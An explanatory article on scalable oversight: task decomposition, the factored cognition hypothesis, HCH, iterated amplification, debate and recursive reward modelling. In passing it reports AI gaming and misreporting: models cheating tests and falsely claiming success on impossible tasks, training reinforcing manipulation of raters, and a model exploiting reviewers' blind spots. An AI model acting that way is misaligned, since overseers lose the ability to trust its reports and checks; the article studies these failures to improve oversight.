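# Dividing Hard Tasks into Subtasks to Train AI, and the Factored Cognition Hypothesis

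## Why is it hard to train an AI on work that people cannot judge?

Task decomposition is a way of training AI systems on work that is too long or too specialised for anyone to judge as a whole. Researchers divide the task into subtasks, divide those again where needed, and use the answers to the subtasks to work out which answers to the whole task are good. OpenAI published an early version in 2018. The approach relies on the factored cognition hypothesis, the unsettled claim that people or models can do hard thinking in general as many small, mostly separate tasks.

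The need for such a method comes from the way AI models learn.

### How a model learns what good work is

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it a wide range of abilities, but predicting text is different from doing a job well, so developers train it further.

The simplest further training is supervised learning on demonstrations. People write good answers to a set of requests, and training adjusts the model until it produces similar ones. This requires people who can do the task well, because a model that learns from mediocre legal briefs will write mediocre ones.

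People can often recognise good work that they could not produce, so developers also collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will pick. It gives every answer a number, r, and the usual formula turns the gap between two numbers into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

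P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices that people made. The reward model can then score any number of answers that no one has read. But it learns only from people's choices, so if people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, it will tend to score the wrong answer higher.

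Those scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn higher rewards more likely. The reward may also come directly from a program, such as one that runs the model's code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task than the people who train it because nobody has to show it how to succeed, but there still has to be a way to tell when it has succeeded.

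All these methods need a training signal, meaning the examples, scores or comparisons that show a model which outputs are better. In practice this signal has to come from somewhere, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) pointed out, although textbooks tend to assume that it is already there.

### Where the signal comes from

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of their training signal. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal, which means a program can check the result, such as who won a game of Go. Most useful tasks have no such program, so they need a human signal. For example, people label photographs or judge whether a car is driving "well", which is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise.

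Other tasks are, in the paper's phrase, "beyond human scale". One person cannot do such a task, or take in enough of it to judge an attempt at it. The paper's examples include setting economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network and designing a public transit system.

Suppose a city has two designs for a transit system and wants to train an AI to pick the better one. The developers could train it to imitate people's judgments of such designs, but Christiano and colleagues note that these may be far from the best available. They could instead train it on how real systems turn out, which would be a sound signal, but each data point would take ten years to arrive.

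### What happens to a stand-in under pressure

Developers usually find a proxy instead, something they can measure soon that tends to go along with what they want. For the transit system, it might be how satisfied passengers say they are. Among ordinary designs, satisfaction probably tracks long-run value well enough. But the proxy stops being a good measure once training optimizes hard for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

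Suppose each output's score S is its true value V plus an error E, where V and E are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Among outputs with a given score, the average true value is S/2. Searching through more outputs finds higher scores, but on average half of each gain is error. True value still rises in this case. But if very large errors are more common than very large true values, a wide enough search finds outputs whose scores are nearly all error, and their average true value falls back toward that of an output picked at random.

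Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it changes the model's outputs, moving them toward whatever scores well. If hiding delays from passengers is an easier way to raise satisfaction than running trains on time, training will reinforce hiding them. Christiano and colleagues worried about this sort of result, in which an agent keeps up fraudulent appearances or manipulates people into giving high ratings.

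A reviewer's approval is a proxy too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training on reviewers' feedback concentrates a model's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. It also cites some developers' figures on models from the first half of 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These tasks were artificial, and the testers could count the false successes because they knew beforehand that the tasks were impossible, whereas nobody has such knowledge about a transit plan.

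### Longer tasks and fuzzier ones

In 2018 this was mostly a concern about future systems. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR has since measured AI progress using a model's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined this as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated a time horizon of around 110 minutes for leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that progress was still fast and was getting harder to measure. By then METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time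 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The time a task takes a human is a rough measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that models progress much more easily from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A 50% success rate also means that whoever receives the work has to find out whether it is correct. This takes little effort where a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics.

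Much other work has no such check. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people can easily recognize a picture of a bus even though it is hard to specify what makes it one. The hard cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because adding reviewers averages out random mistakes but not mistakes they all share.

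Models seem weaker on work that is hard to judge. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, although METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, thinks models lag on such work by a couple of years at most, because tasks vary in how easily they can be checked and skill carries over from more checkable tasks to less checkable ones. One piece of evidence is a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments, on which models' ratings should match those of experts by the first half of 2028 if the trend holds.

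A benchmark of this kind scores models against experts, so it can show a model catching up with them. It is of little use after that, when a model that disagrees with the experts might be correct. Todd may well be right about the speed of progress on fuzzy work, and faster progress means models will reach that point sooner.

On some questions, AI models already outperform some of the people who might judge their answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small model by current standards, on questions about factual knowledge, long documents and deception. On the test questions, the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. The model was wrong and the participants right on only 8.9% of questions. The researchers then showed participants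 the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because participants adopted correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly where the model was wrong. Specialists would presumably have done better, but they are scarce, and a training run needs a great many judgments.

Developers can instead use another language model as the judge. They tell it what to look for and ask it to score an output or pick the better of two. A model judge is cheap and often more accurate than an untrained person. But it may share blind spots with the model it is judging, as Xu and colleagues warn, and deceptive inputs can fool it. Once training optimises for its verdicts, they become another proxy for good work. And when a task is too large for people to evaluate, someone still has to establish that the judge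 is right, which is the original problem.

Current models usually write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. A person can check this chain of thought for bad steps rather than judge only the conclusion. This helps to some extent, but the chain may be very long, and the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

### Dividing the transit problem

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that aim to give accurate feedback on AI work that people cannot judge unaided. One is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Another is decomposition, which Christiano and colleagues illustrated with the two transit designs when they proposed iterated amplification, a training method based on decomposition.

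Repeatedly decomposing a task produces a task tree. The root is the original task, here "which design is better?" In their tree, the root splits into comparing the designs' usefulness, comparing their total cost, and searching for risks in each. Usefulness splits into the needs that each design serves well or badly, its capacity and likely use, and its general performance. Cost splits into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs, and the weighing of costs now against costs later. The leaves are the tasks at the ends of the branches, small enough for someone to do directly. The last column below is an addition to their tree and shows how far a person could check each answer.

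| Branch | Leaf | Could a person check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Average speeds and waiting times | Yes, from the two timetables |
| Usefulness | Capacity on key routes | Yes: 12 trains an hour with 800 places each can carry 9,600 people |
| Usefulness | Present transit use and its trend | The counts, yes; the projection needs judgment |
| Usefulness | Groups of users that a design serves badly | Each group on the list, yes; whether the list is complete needs judgment |
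| Cost | Costs of comparable projects | The figures, yes; what counts as comparable needs judgment |
| Cost | Interest rates on debt | Present rates, yes |
| Cost | Social consequences in the city | Needs judgment |
| Cost | How much to favour the present over the future | Needs judgment, and no fact settles it |
| Risks | Possible problems with each design | Each problem on the list, yes; whether the search missed one needs judgment |

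A city official with a few days could therefore check much of the tree. Some leaves still require judgment, but there a person can at least see what they are judging. Judgment is also needed in recomposition, the step that combines the answers to the subtasks into an answer to the original task. Someone has to decide how many minutes of waiting are worth a given sum of money, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this takes value judgments. Recomposition also requires care with evidence. If the construction and maintenance estimates are both based on the same earlier project, one mistake about that project shifts both, and an official who treats them as independent will be too confident. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods of scalable oversight have no good solution to this problem of correlated evidence.

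Each leaf is easy to check largely because it needs little context, which here means everything a person or model can see while working on one subtask. Someone comparing waiting times needs two timetables but no information about interest rates. But if one timetable assumes a tunnel that the cost estimate leaves out, both leaves can be correct given what their workers saw, and the comparison of the designs will still be wrong. When OpenAI divided up the defence of a computer network, it listed attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and a separate subtask on how the two might interact, which someone has to think of including.

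## What does the factored cognition hypothesis claim?

Most people with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but not one about a field of physics they have never heard of. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, the non-profit that introduced the term, builds a thought experiment on this limit. During the 15 minutes, a person can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has only 15 minutes, but works so fast that the person receives its answer at once. The thought experiment then gives each copy 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

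One level of assistants supplies about 25 hours of work, two levels about 2,500 hours, and three levels about 250,000 hours, which is more than a century of full-time work. Yet nobody in the tree thinks about the problem for more than 15 minutes. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, hard thinking in general can still be done this way.

### From HCH to Ought

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the paper with the transit example. In a post from January 2016, Christiano imagined a person called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a republication of that post, names the process HCH, an acronym that contains itself. If H(Q, M) is what the person replies to question Q with machine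 M at hand, then

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

This equation does not always determine what HCH would answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, it reduces to HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which any answer satisfies. The recursion ends only if Hugh answers what he can and otherwise asks for something simpler. One commenter on the post gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh could prove if he had three lemmas. He asks for each one, and the copy working on the first lemma asks for smaller lemmas, and so on until some copy can prove one directly. Christiano agreed that HCH has many solutions when the recursion never ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

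Christiano proposed HCH as the best way then known to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with unlimited help in thinking. Ought, led by Andreas Stuhlmüller with Christiano on its board, turned this into a research programme. Ought wanted training data, and people taking small, explicit steps can be recorded for a model to learn to imitate, whereas an expert's thinking over ten years cannot.

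### Inside a cognitive workspace

Ought gave each worker a cognitive workspace containing one question, the worker's notes and any answers to the worker's sub-questions. The worker could write notes, ask a sub-question, open a piece of data, or reply, which closed the workspace. Each sub-question opened a new workspace for a different worker, who saw only that sub-question and not the problem it came from.

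Each workspace has a budget of calls to further workers, which keeps the tree finite. The worker decides how many of those calls each sub-question may use, and unused calls go back to the parent workspace.

Workers are deliberately isolated. Short time limits and a new worker for each workspace prevent anyone from building up an understanding that isn't in the record. But real assistants take time to answer, which gives a worker who waits for them extra time to think. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* therefore favours passing the workspace to someone new whenever a sub-question interrupts the work. The new worker has only the notes to go on, so even a single workspace may have no one who works on it from start to finish.

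Ought uses pointers so that workers can handle tasks about a whole book while exchanging only short messages. A pointer is a label, such as #1, that stands for an object of any size. If #1 stands for a book, a worker can pass it on unopened, or open it and see the first sentence followed by #2, which points to the rest. Questions and replies can both include pointers, so either can refer to a long text while staying short.

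One of Ought's example questions is how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub. The table shows a small tree for it. The dime's volume is Ought's figure, and the other numbers are rough guesses for illustration.

| Workspace | Question | What the worker sees besides the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many dimes would fill a bathtub? | The answers from 2, 3 and 4 | About 640,000 |
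| 2 | What is the volume of a dime? | Nothing | 0.34 cm³ |
| 3 | What is the volume of a bathtub? | The answer from 5 | 360,000 cm³ |
| 4 | What share of a container do loose coins fill? | Nothing | 60% |
| 5 | How long, wide and deep is a bathtub inside? | Nothing | 150, 60 and 40 cm |

The worker at the top calculates 360,000 × 0.6 / 0.34. If that worker forgets about the gaps between coins and never opens workspace 4, the answer is about 1,060,000. The other workers cannot notice the mistake, because none of them knows that the dimes are going into the bathtub.

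One safeguard is to ask first how to approach the problem, which makes choosing a decomposition another task for the tree. In Ought's version, the top worker requests a list of five approaches and then asks for the result of each. If one approach gives 640,000 and another 1,060,000, the worker has a reason to look for what is missing.

### Running any algorithm and finding the right one

With sub-questions and pointers, a tree of workers can run any algorithm because it can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape, following a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines can run any program. A worker can carry out one step by reading the current symbol, looking up the rule, writing the new symbol and passing on pointers to the tape on either side, without seeing anything else. So a large enough tree could solve any problem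 that a computer program could solve, if it were given the program.

This result is weaker than it may seem. A worker who takes ten seconds per step would need over 300 years for a billion steps, although this matters less if a trained model can eventually replace the tree. The larger problem is that someone has to supply the program. A worker who only looks up symbols also doesn't judge whether the program is good, which removes much of the reason for having people in the tree. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether workers doing short, isolated tasks can together find a good method as well as carry it out.

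It matters who finds the way to divide a task. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer (2022) uses the word "recipe" for a program that specifies how to divide a task. If a researcher writes a recipe and language models follow it successfully, the task can be divided, but the researcher may have already done the hardest thinking without dividing it into parts.

People disagree widely about what a tree could find on its own. A commenter asked Christiano to imagine ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of work. Christiano guessed that, with pointers and depending on the person, such a tree might get from no calculus to general relativity, though "most people aren't so optimistic". The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Since the tree has ample labour, the disagreement is about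 whether notes can replace fluency.

### How much the hypothesis covers

HCH is a family of schemes. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts formalising factored cognition, pointed out that it varies with the person being copied and the time each copy gets. A tree of physicists with a month each is much more likely to succeed than a tree of school-leavers with 15 minutes each.

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in which tasks they cover. Some tasks obviously divide well. To multiply 351 by 5,019, one worker can find 300 × 5,019, another can find 50 × 5,019, and a third can add those results and one more 5,019 to get 1,761,669. But the hypothesis is false if it covers every question that has a true answer. The alignment researcher Abram Demski gave the example of what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. There may be a true answer, but no amount of reasoning will recover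 it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested defining the correct answer as whatever people would justifiably believe after plenty of time to reflect, which in this case is presumably that nobody knows. The version worth arguing about covers hard questions in general, as long as someone could answer them by some other means.

The hypothesis also depends on bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between workers. In a low-bandwidth tree each message is a sentence or two, while in a high-bandwidth tree workers exchange long documents. Short messages are easier for a model to learn from and leave less room to mislead or manipulate the reader. But people have some knowledge that they can use only when they see a lot at once, as Christiano noted in *Towards formalizing universality*. For example, an editor may need to read a whole chapter to tell that its tone is wrong. If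 workers may take a month and send each other full reports, the scheme resembles an ordinary research organisation, so its ability to do difficult work is unsurprising. The low-bandwidth claim is bolder and would be more useful for training.

### What it means for the answers to match

The hypothesis says that divided work can be as good as undivided work, and there are several ways to understand this.

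The strictest version of the hypothesis is that the tree gives the same answer to each question as the person would have given alone. This is easy to test on small tasks. But matching the person's answer is a poor goal when that answer is unreliable, and for a task beyond human scale there is no such answer to compare with.

Another interpretation is that the tree is right as often as the person. The two could still give different answers to many questions. On 100 yes-or-no questions, if each got 80 right and they never missed the same question, they would disagree on 40. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, so experimenters have to use questions that someone can already answer.

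The third sense is that the person would endorse the tree's answer on reflection, even if it differs from their first opinion. This is closest to what Christiano and Ought wanted. Ought aimed to capture reasoning that people would approve of, and expected that making it explicit would change how they think. This sense needs no answer key, but nobody can observe the end of unlimited reflection. The claim also becomes circular if HCH is the definition of a person's enlightened judgment, because any answer HCH gives would then match that judgment. Testing the claim requires a definition of reflection that doesn't depend on the tree, such as the same person working on the question for a year.

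A tree could match a person in all these senses and still be weaker than an AI trained only on results, which would give developers a reason to use that AI instead. Christiano wrote that, in the best case, practical versions of HCH would be as capable as the learning algorithm underneath them while still reflecting the human's judgment, but that it was unclear whether to expect this. Christiano guessed that a model that only predicts what the assisted human would say would probably fall short, but that a model that searches for the output the assisted human rates highest could probably keep up.

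*Towards formalizing universality* further requires that a tree supervising another AI be "ascription universal". Christiano uses this term for a system that is better informed than any computation up to a given size, including about things the computation has learned but does not report. Suppose an AI recommends a transit design because it has learned which cost estimates reviewers fail to question. A tree might answer every question about the design reasonably well without detecting why the AI recommended it.

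It would be too much to ask that the system be more accurate about every single quantity, since a badly informed rival will sometimes guess luckily. Christiano instead considers an outside observer with expectations E. Let E₁ be the system's estimates and E₂ the beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to the rival. The system dominates the rival if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

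E[X | Φ] = E[E₁(X) | Φ]

The observer accepts the system's estimate even after hearing what the rival believes. If the system estimates that a tunnel will cost $2 billion and the rival's reasoning implies $3 billion, the observer still expects it to cost $2 billion. An observer who trusts the system this much would not expect the rival to trick the system.

This standard is demanding because it rises with the rival's abilities and covers rules of thumb that a model has learned from data and nobody has put into words. It also depends on the observer. A system that relies on Alice's judgment cannot be universal from Christiano's point of view unless Alice knows everything Christiano knows. Christiano called the definition preliminary and doubted that HCH would meet it if its workers had to handle arbitrarily complex inputs, because such inputs could lead people to behave badly.

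### Finding a decomposition and checking one

Harth's formal model helps to show which training methods need the hypothesis. In it, an explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ, followed by the statement that s₁, …, sₙ together imply s. Anyone who disputes s must dispute something on the list, possibly the last item. Each statement has a number for how hard a given person finds it to verify. Explaining the items on the list, and then the items in those explanations, produces a tree.

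One example is the statement that there are infinitely many prime numbers. One explanation starts with the fact that multiplying the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that no prime on the list divides. It adds that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and that these two facts together imply the statement. Most people who remember some school mathematics can follow this explanation, but far fewer would think of it.

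A toy version of the search, adapted from one of Harth's exercises, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a statement has 10,000 possible explanations, only one of them easy enough to use, and a worker has time to look at 100 picked at random. The worker has a 1% chance of finding the right one, while someone who can search all 10,000 is certain to find it. Harth therefore leaned against the view that HCH would be superintelligent. Shah was less pessimistic, because the aim is to approximate a tree of perhaps 10³⁰ people, and something close to brute force might work on that scale. That would depend on how soon workers can tell that a choice was wrong. If they can check each choice separately, 10³⁰ people are more than enough. If they can only check a complete chain of choices, with 10,000 options for each choice and one attempt per person, they could try every chain of seven choices but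 not every chain of eight.

The model leaves out the work of supplying the context that workers in a real tree need to understand each statement. For example, a line such as "y = ab" means nothing to a worker who has not seen where y, a and b came from.

Shah distinguished two forms of the hypothesis in a reply to Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In the strong form, a person can either answer any question directly or find a way to divide it and combine the sub-answers correctly. In the weak form, every question has a suitable tree of subquestions, and a person can check each part of the tree but may need someone else to find it.

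Iterated amplification needs the strong form, because its training signal comes from people dividing questions and combining the answers. HCH also needs it if its answers are to serve as a standard of correctness. Debate needs only the weak form, as long as the debaters can find the tree. The honest debater gives an answer and the sub-answers that support it, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they continue down to something the judge can verify. In a tree with ten levels of branching and ten branches at each point, the judge follows a single path of ten steps and sees only one of the ten billion leaves.

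Demski argued that debate may not need even the weak form of the hypothesis. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has a defeater in turn. In this version of debate, a player gains 1 point for apparently defeating the previous argument and loses 2 if the next reply apparently defeats theirs. A player who concedes loses no further points. Attacking therefore raises a player's expected score only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be defeated in return. If true objections are hard to rebut and false ones are easy to rebut, both players do best by being honest, and nobody has to divide the original question into parts.

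Demski had chosen this unusual scoring to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever. After a discussion with Shah, Demski conceded that if such a player can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell an honest outcome from a dishonest one, and withdrew much of the case for the scoring. Shah suggested assuming that convincing dishonest replies cannot always be found, while Demski preferred to assume only that they are harder to find during training. Shah also withdrew his claim that Demski's assumptions imply the weak form of the hypothesis. The modest argument that remains is that debate might protect a judge from bad arguments without any factored cognition, provided that convincing lies cannot always be found or are harder to find than the truth. The judge would still have to be able to assess the answer once the relevant considerations had been presented.

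## How does a tree of subtasks become a training signal?

Iterated amplification trains a model on answers that a person and copies of the model work out together by dividing questions. It depends on the strong form of the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can divide any task they cannot do directly. The smallest subtasks can be as small as deciding whether one line in a server's log looks suspicious, an example OpenAI gave.

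A full task tree could supply answers to train on, but a single training example might take millions of subtasks. Christiano and colleagues therefore expand only the top level of the tree and have the model being trained answer the subquestions.

### Opening one level

The paper calls the human expert H and the model X. Amplify^H(X) stands for the system that H and several copies of X form together. H reads a question Q and asks a first subquestion, Q₁, which a copy of X answers. H sees that answer, A₁, before choosing Q₂. After a fixed number of subquestions, k, H gives a final answer, A. The transcript of the whole exchange is

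τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

A human, H, answers a question, Q, with help from several copies of a model, X. This step is called amplification because H and the copies together should do better than one copy alone. In distillation, X learns to produce the answer, A, directly from Q, without asking subquestions.

X needs far more answers than a person has time to produce, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. It only has to learn which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the answers, which should take fewer examples than learning to answer whole questions. Training then consists of four processes that run at the same time:

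1. H answers some questions with help from X, and the system records the transcripts.
2. H′ learns from those transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X learns to give those answers directly.

The processes have to overlap because X keeps changing. If H′ were trained only on transcripts from early in training, when X mostly produced nonsense, it would not learn how to use good answers. H therefore has to keep supplying new transcripts.

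X starts out answering at random, so at first H gets no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. As X improves, the combined system of H and X produces better answers for X to copy. H only needs to divide a question into one level of subquestions at a time, because X's answer to a subquestion already draws on earlier training, when the combined system answered that subquestion by dividing it further.

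If X gave exactly the answers that H would give when consulting copies of X, then X(Q) = H(Q, X) would hold for every question Q. This is the equation that defines HCH, with X in place of the ideal machine. In practice, X stays a little behind because it is always imitating a system slightly better than itself. To keep the training target stable, Christiano and colleagues used an average of recent versions of X to answer the subquestions.

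### The 13th power of a permutation

One of the paper's tasks shows what X must already have learned at each stage. A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. Here is one on the numbers 1 to 8:

1→5, 2→7, 3→6, 4→8, 5→2, 6→1, 7→4, 8→3

The 13th power, σ¹³(1), is where 1 ends up after 13 applications of σ. H divides such questions by halving the power:

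σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))
σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

To find σ¹³(1), H first asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 3. H then asks for σ⁶(3), and X answers 4. Finally, H looks up σ(4), which is 8. X trains on the result, σ¹³(1) = 8, but not on the steps.

X could supply the sixth powers because it had learned them in the same way. To find σ⁶(1), H asked X for σ³(1), which is 7, and then for σ³(7), which is 3. To find the cubes, H looked up σ three times, without help from X. The paper calls these look-ups primitive questions. They always return the correct answer, and they are the combined system's only source of facts about the particular permutation.

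| Powers X is learning | Example of H's division | What X must already be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | σ³(x) = σ(σ(σ(x))) | Nothing |
| 4 to 7 | σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x)) | Powers 2 and 3 |
| 8 to 15 | σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))) | Powers 4 to 7 |
| 16 to 31 | σ²⁷(x) = σ(σ¹³(σ¹³(x))) | Powers 8 to 15 |
| 32 to 63 | σ⁵⁴(x) = σ²⁷(σ²⁷(x)) | Powers 16 to 31 |

From the second row on, H asks X two questions and makes at most one look-up, no matter how large the power is. A fully expanded tree for σ⁶³(x) would need 63 look-ups, and that number roughly doubles with each further level.

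The training questions have to include the subquestions, or X will never learn to answer them. If the researchers had drawn powers evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3% of the questions would have been squares or cubes, and all the other questions depend on those. They instead chose a row of the table first and then a power within it, so each row supplied about a fifth of the questions. They noted that designing this mix for realistic tasks would be a job in itself.

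Accuracy fell slightly from each row to the next. The combined system needed two correct answers from the row above, so it was a little less accurate on a new row than X was on the previous one. X, which was copying the combined system, was a little less accurate than that system.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks with known algorithms, but treated the algorithms as unknown. A short hand-written program replaced the human H.

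| Task | Question | How the program divides it | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications? | Halves k | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Asks for the two others, then looks up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Asks for a point on the way to the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
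| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | Asks for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that fit a pattern? | Fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the two sums | 10,000 |

The shortest-path program could also improve on X's current answer. To find the first point on a route, it compared X's suggestion with a second candidate, sometimes a random neighbour of the starting point x. If both were next to x, it used X's estimates of their distances to the destination and kept the one that seemed closer. X could therefore get better at choosing routes without being given the correct ones.

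Training on each task began with instances of size 8. The size increased, up to 64, whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than supervised learning on the true answers.

The program had to answer between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, hundreds of times fewer than the tens of millions of labelled examples that supervised learning needed. X still trained on a huge number of answers, but H′ and X generated them. Producing an answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each model, and X then trained on that answer about ten times. Generating the data therefore took about as much computation as training on it, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

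The experiment shows that a model can learn even though its training targets keep changing and it never sees the true answers, at least when the rule for dividing questions is correct. This was worth checking because a model that trains on its own output could easily have ended up producing nonsense. The reduction in labels is less informative, because rules like "halve the power" are very short and the researchers expected realistic decompositions to need many more examples.

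The experiment is also not evidence for the factored cognition hypothesis. The researchers wrote that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The results also don't show whether a model could learn to imitate the messy decompositions that people would produce. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) points out that the 2018 experiment trained a new model for each task, and that each task broke down into smaller versions of itself. The transit question, by contrast, breaks down into questions about tunnels, debt and waiting times, which have little in common. The paper suggests trying school mathematics next, with one model that learns many kinds of decomposition.

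### Learning with and without a winner

Iterated amplification closely resembles an earlier method for games called expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "expert" was a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. The "apprentice" was a neural network that learned to predict the search program's choices without searching.

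The apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. The researchers then used the apprentice to point the search toward promising moves. The guided search ran at half the speed but won 97% of games against the original. Doubling the simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56%. A better search gives the next apprentice better moves to copy, and after repeated rounds the program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion.

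DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used the same loop, with 1,600 steps of search per move. In the 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano called it a proof of concept for amplification, with search in the role of H and the copies of X. But a commenter noted that someone eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the predictions tied to reality. The reply conceded that this makes AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. A game of Go has a winner even when both players are terrible, but a question about transit has no such result to learn from.

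In the permutation example, suppose H forgets the final look-up whenever the power is odd. H then answers cubes as if they were squares, and the mistake carries upward, so X learns σ⁸(1) as the answer to σ¹³(1). With the permutation above, that gives 1 instead of 8. Training would seem to be going well, because X and the combined system would agree on every question. Someone could discover the mistake only by comparing X's answers with the true ones, which nobody has for the tasks the method is meant for.

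Many later self-training systems rely on an outside check, as expert iteration does. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had models write easier variants of calculus problems and practise on them, which raised a small model's accuracy on undergraduate integration from 1% to 82%. Integration suits this approach because differentiating an answer shows whether it is right. The easier problems are practice material rather than parts of the harder one, so their answers don't have to be combined.

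Even a perfect check may not let a model improve without limit. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model on its own correct solutions to programming puzzles, using an exact interpreter to check them. The model improved from round to round, but the gains did not accelerate. When both versions had many attempts at each problem, the original model overtook the trained one in every run. Training had made the model more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally. However, the method did not divide problems into subtasks, which might help a model reach solutions it would practically never find in one attempt.

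Some training loops don't need correct answers to the harder problems. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models trained on their own answers moved gradually from easy arithmetic and maze problems to hard ones. Gradually increasing the difficulty can therefore improve a model to some extent even without decomposition, though the paper suggests using stronger methods of checking answers for problems beyond arithmetic and mazes.

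### Dividing the evaluation instead

In the 2018 experiment, X copied the combined system's answers. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, X would instead learn to maximize a reward provided by the combined system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) develops a version of this called recursive reward modelling.

People begin by training an agent, A₁, on something they can judge themselves. A₁ then helps a person judge the work of a second agent, A₂, and the person's verdicts train the reward model that A₂ learns from. In general, Aₖ₋₁ helps people evaluate Aₖ. The helper might summarise long material or solve a small problem that the person has split off.

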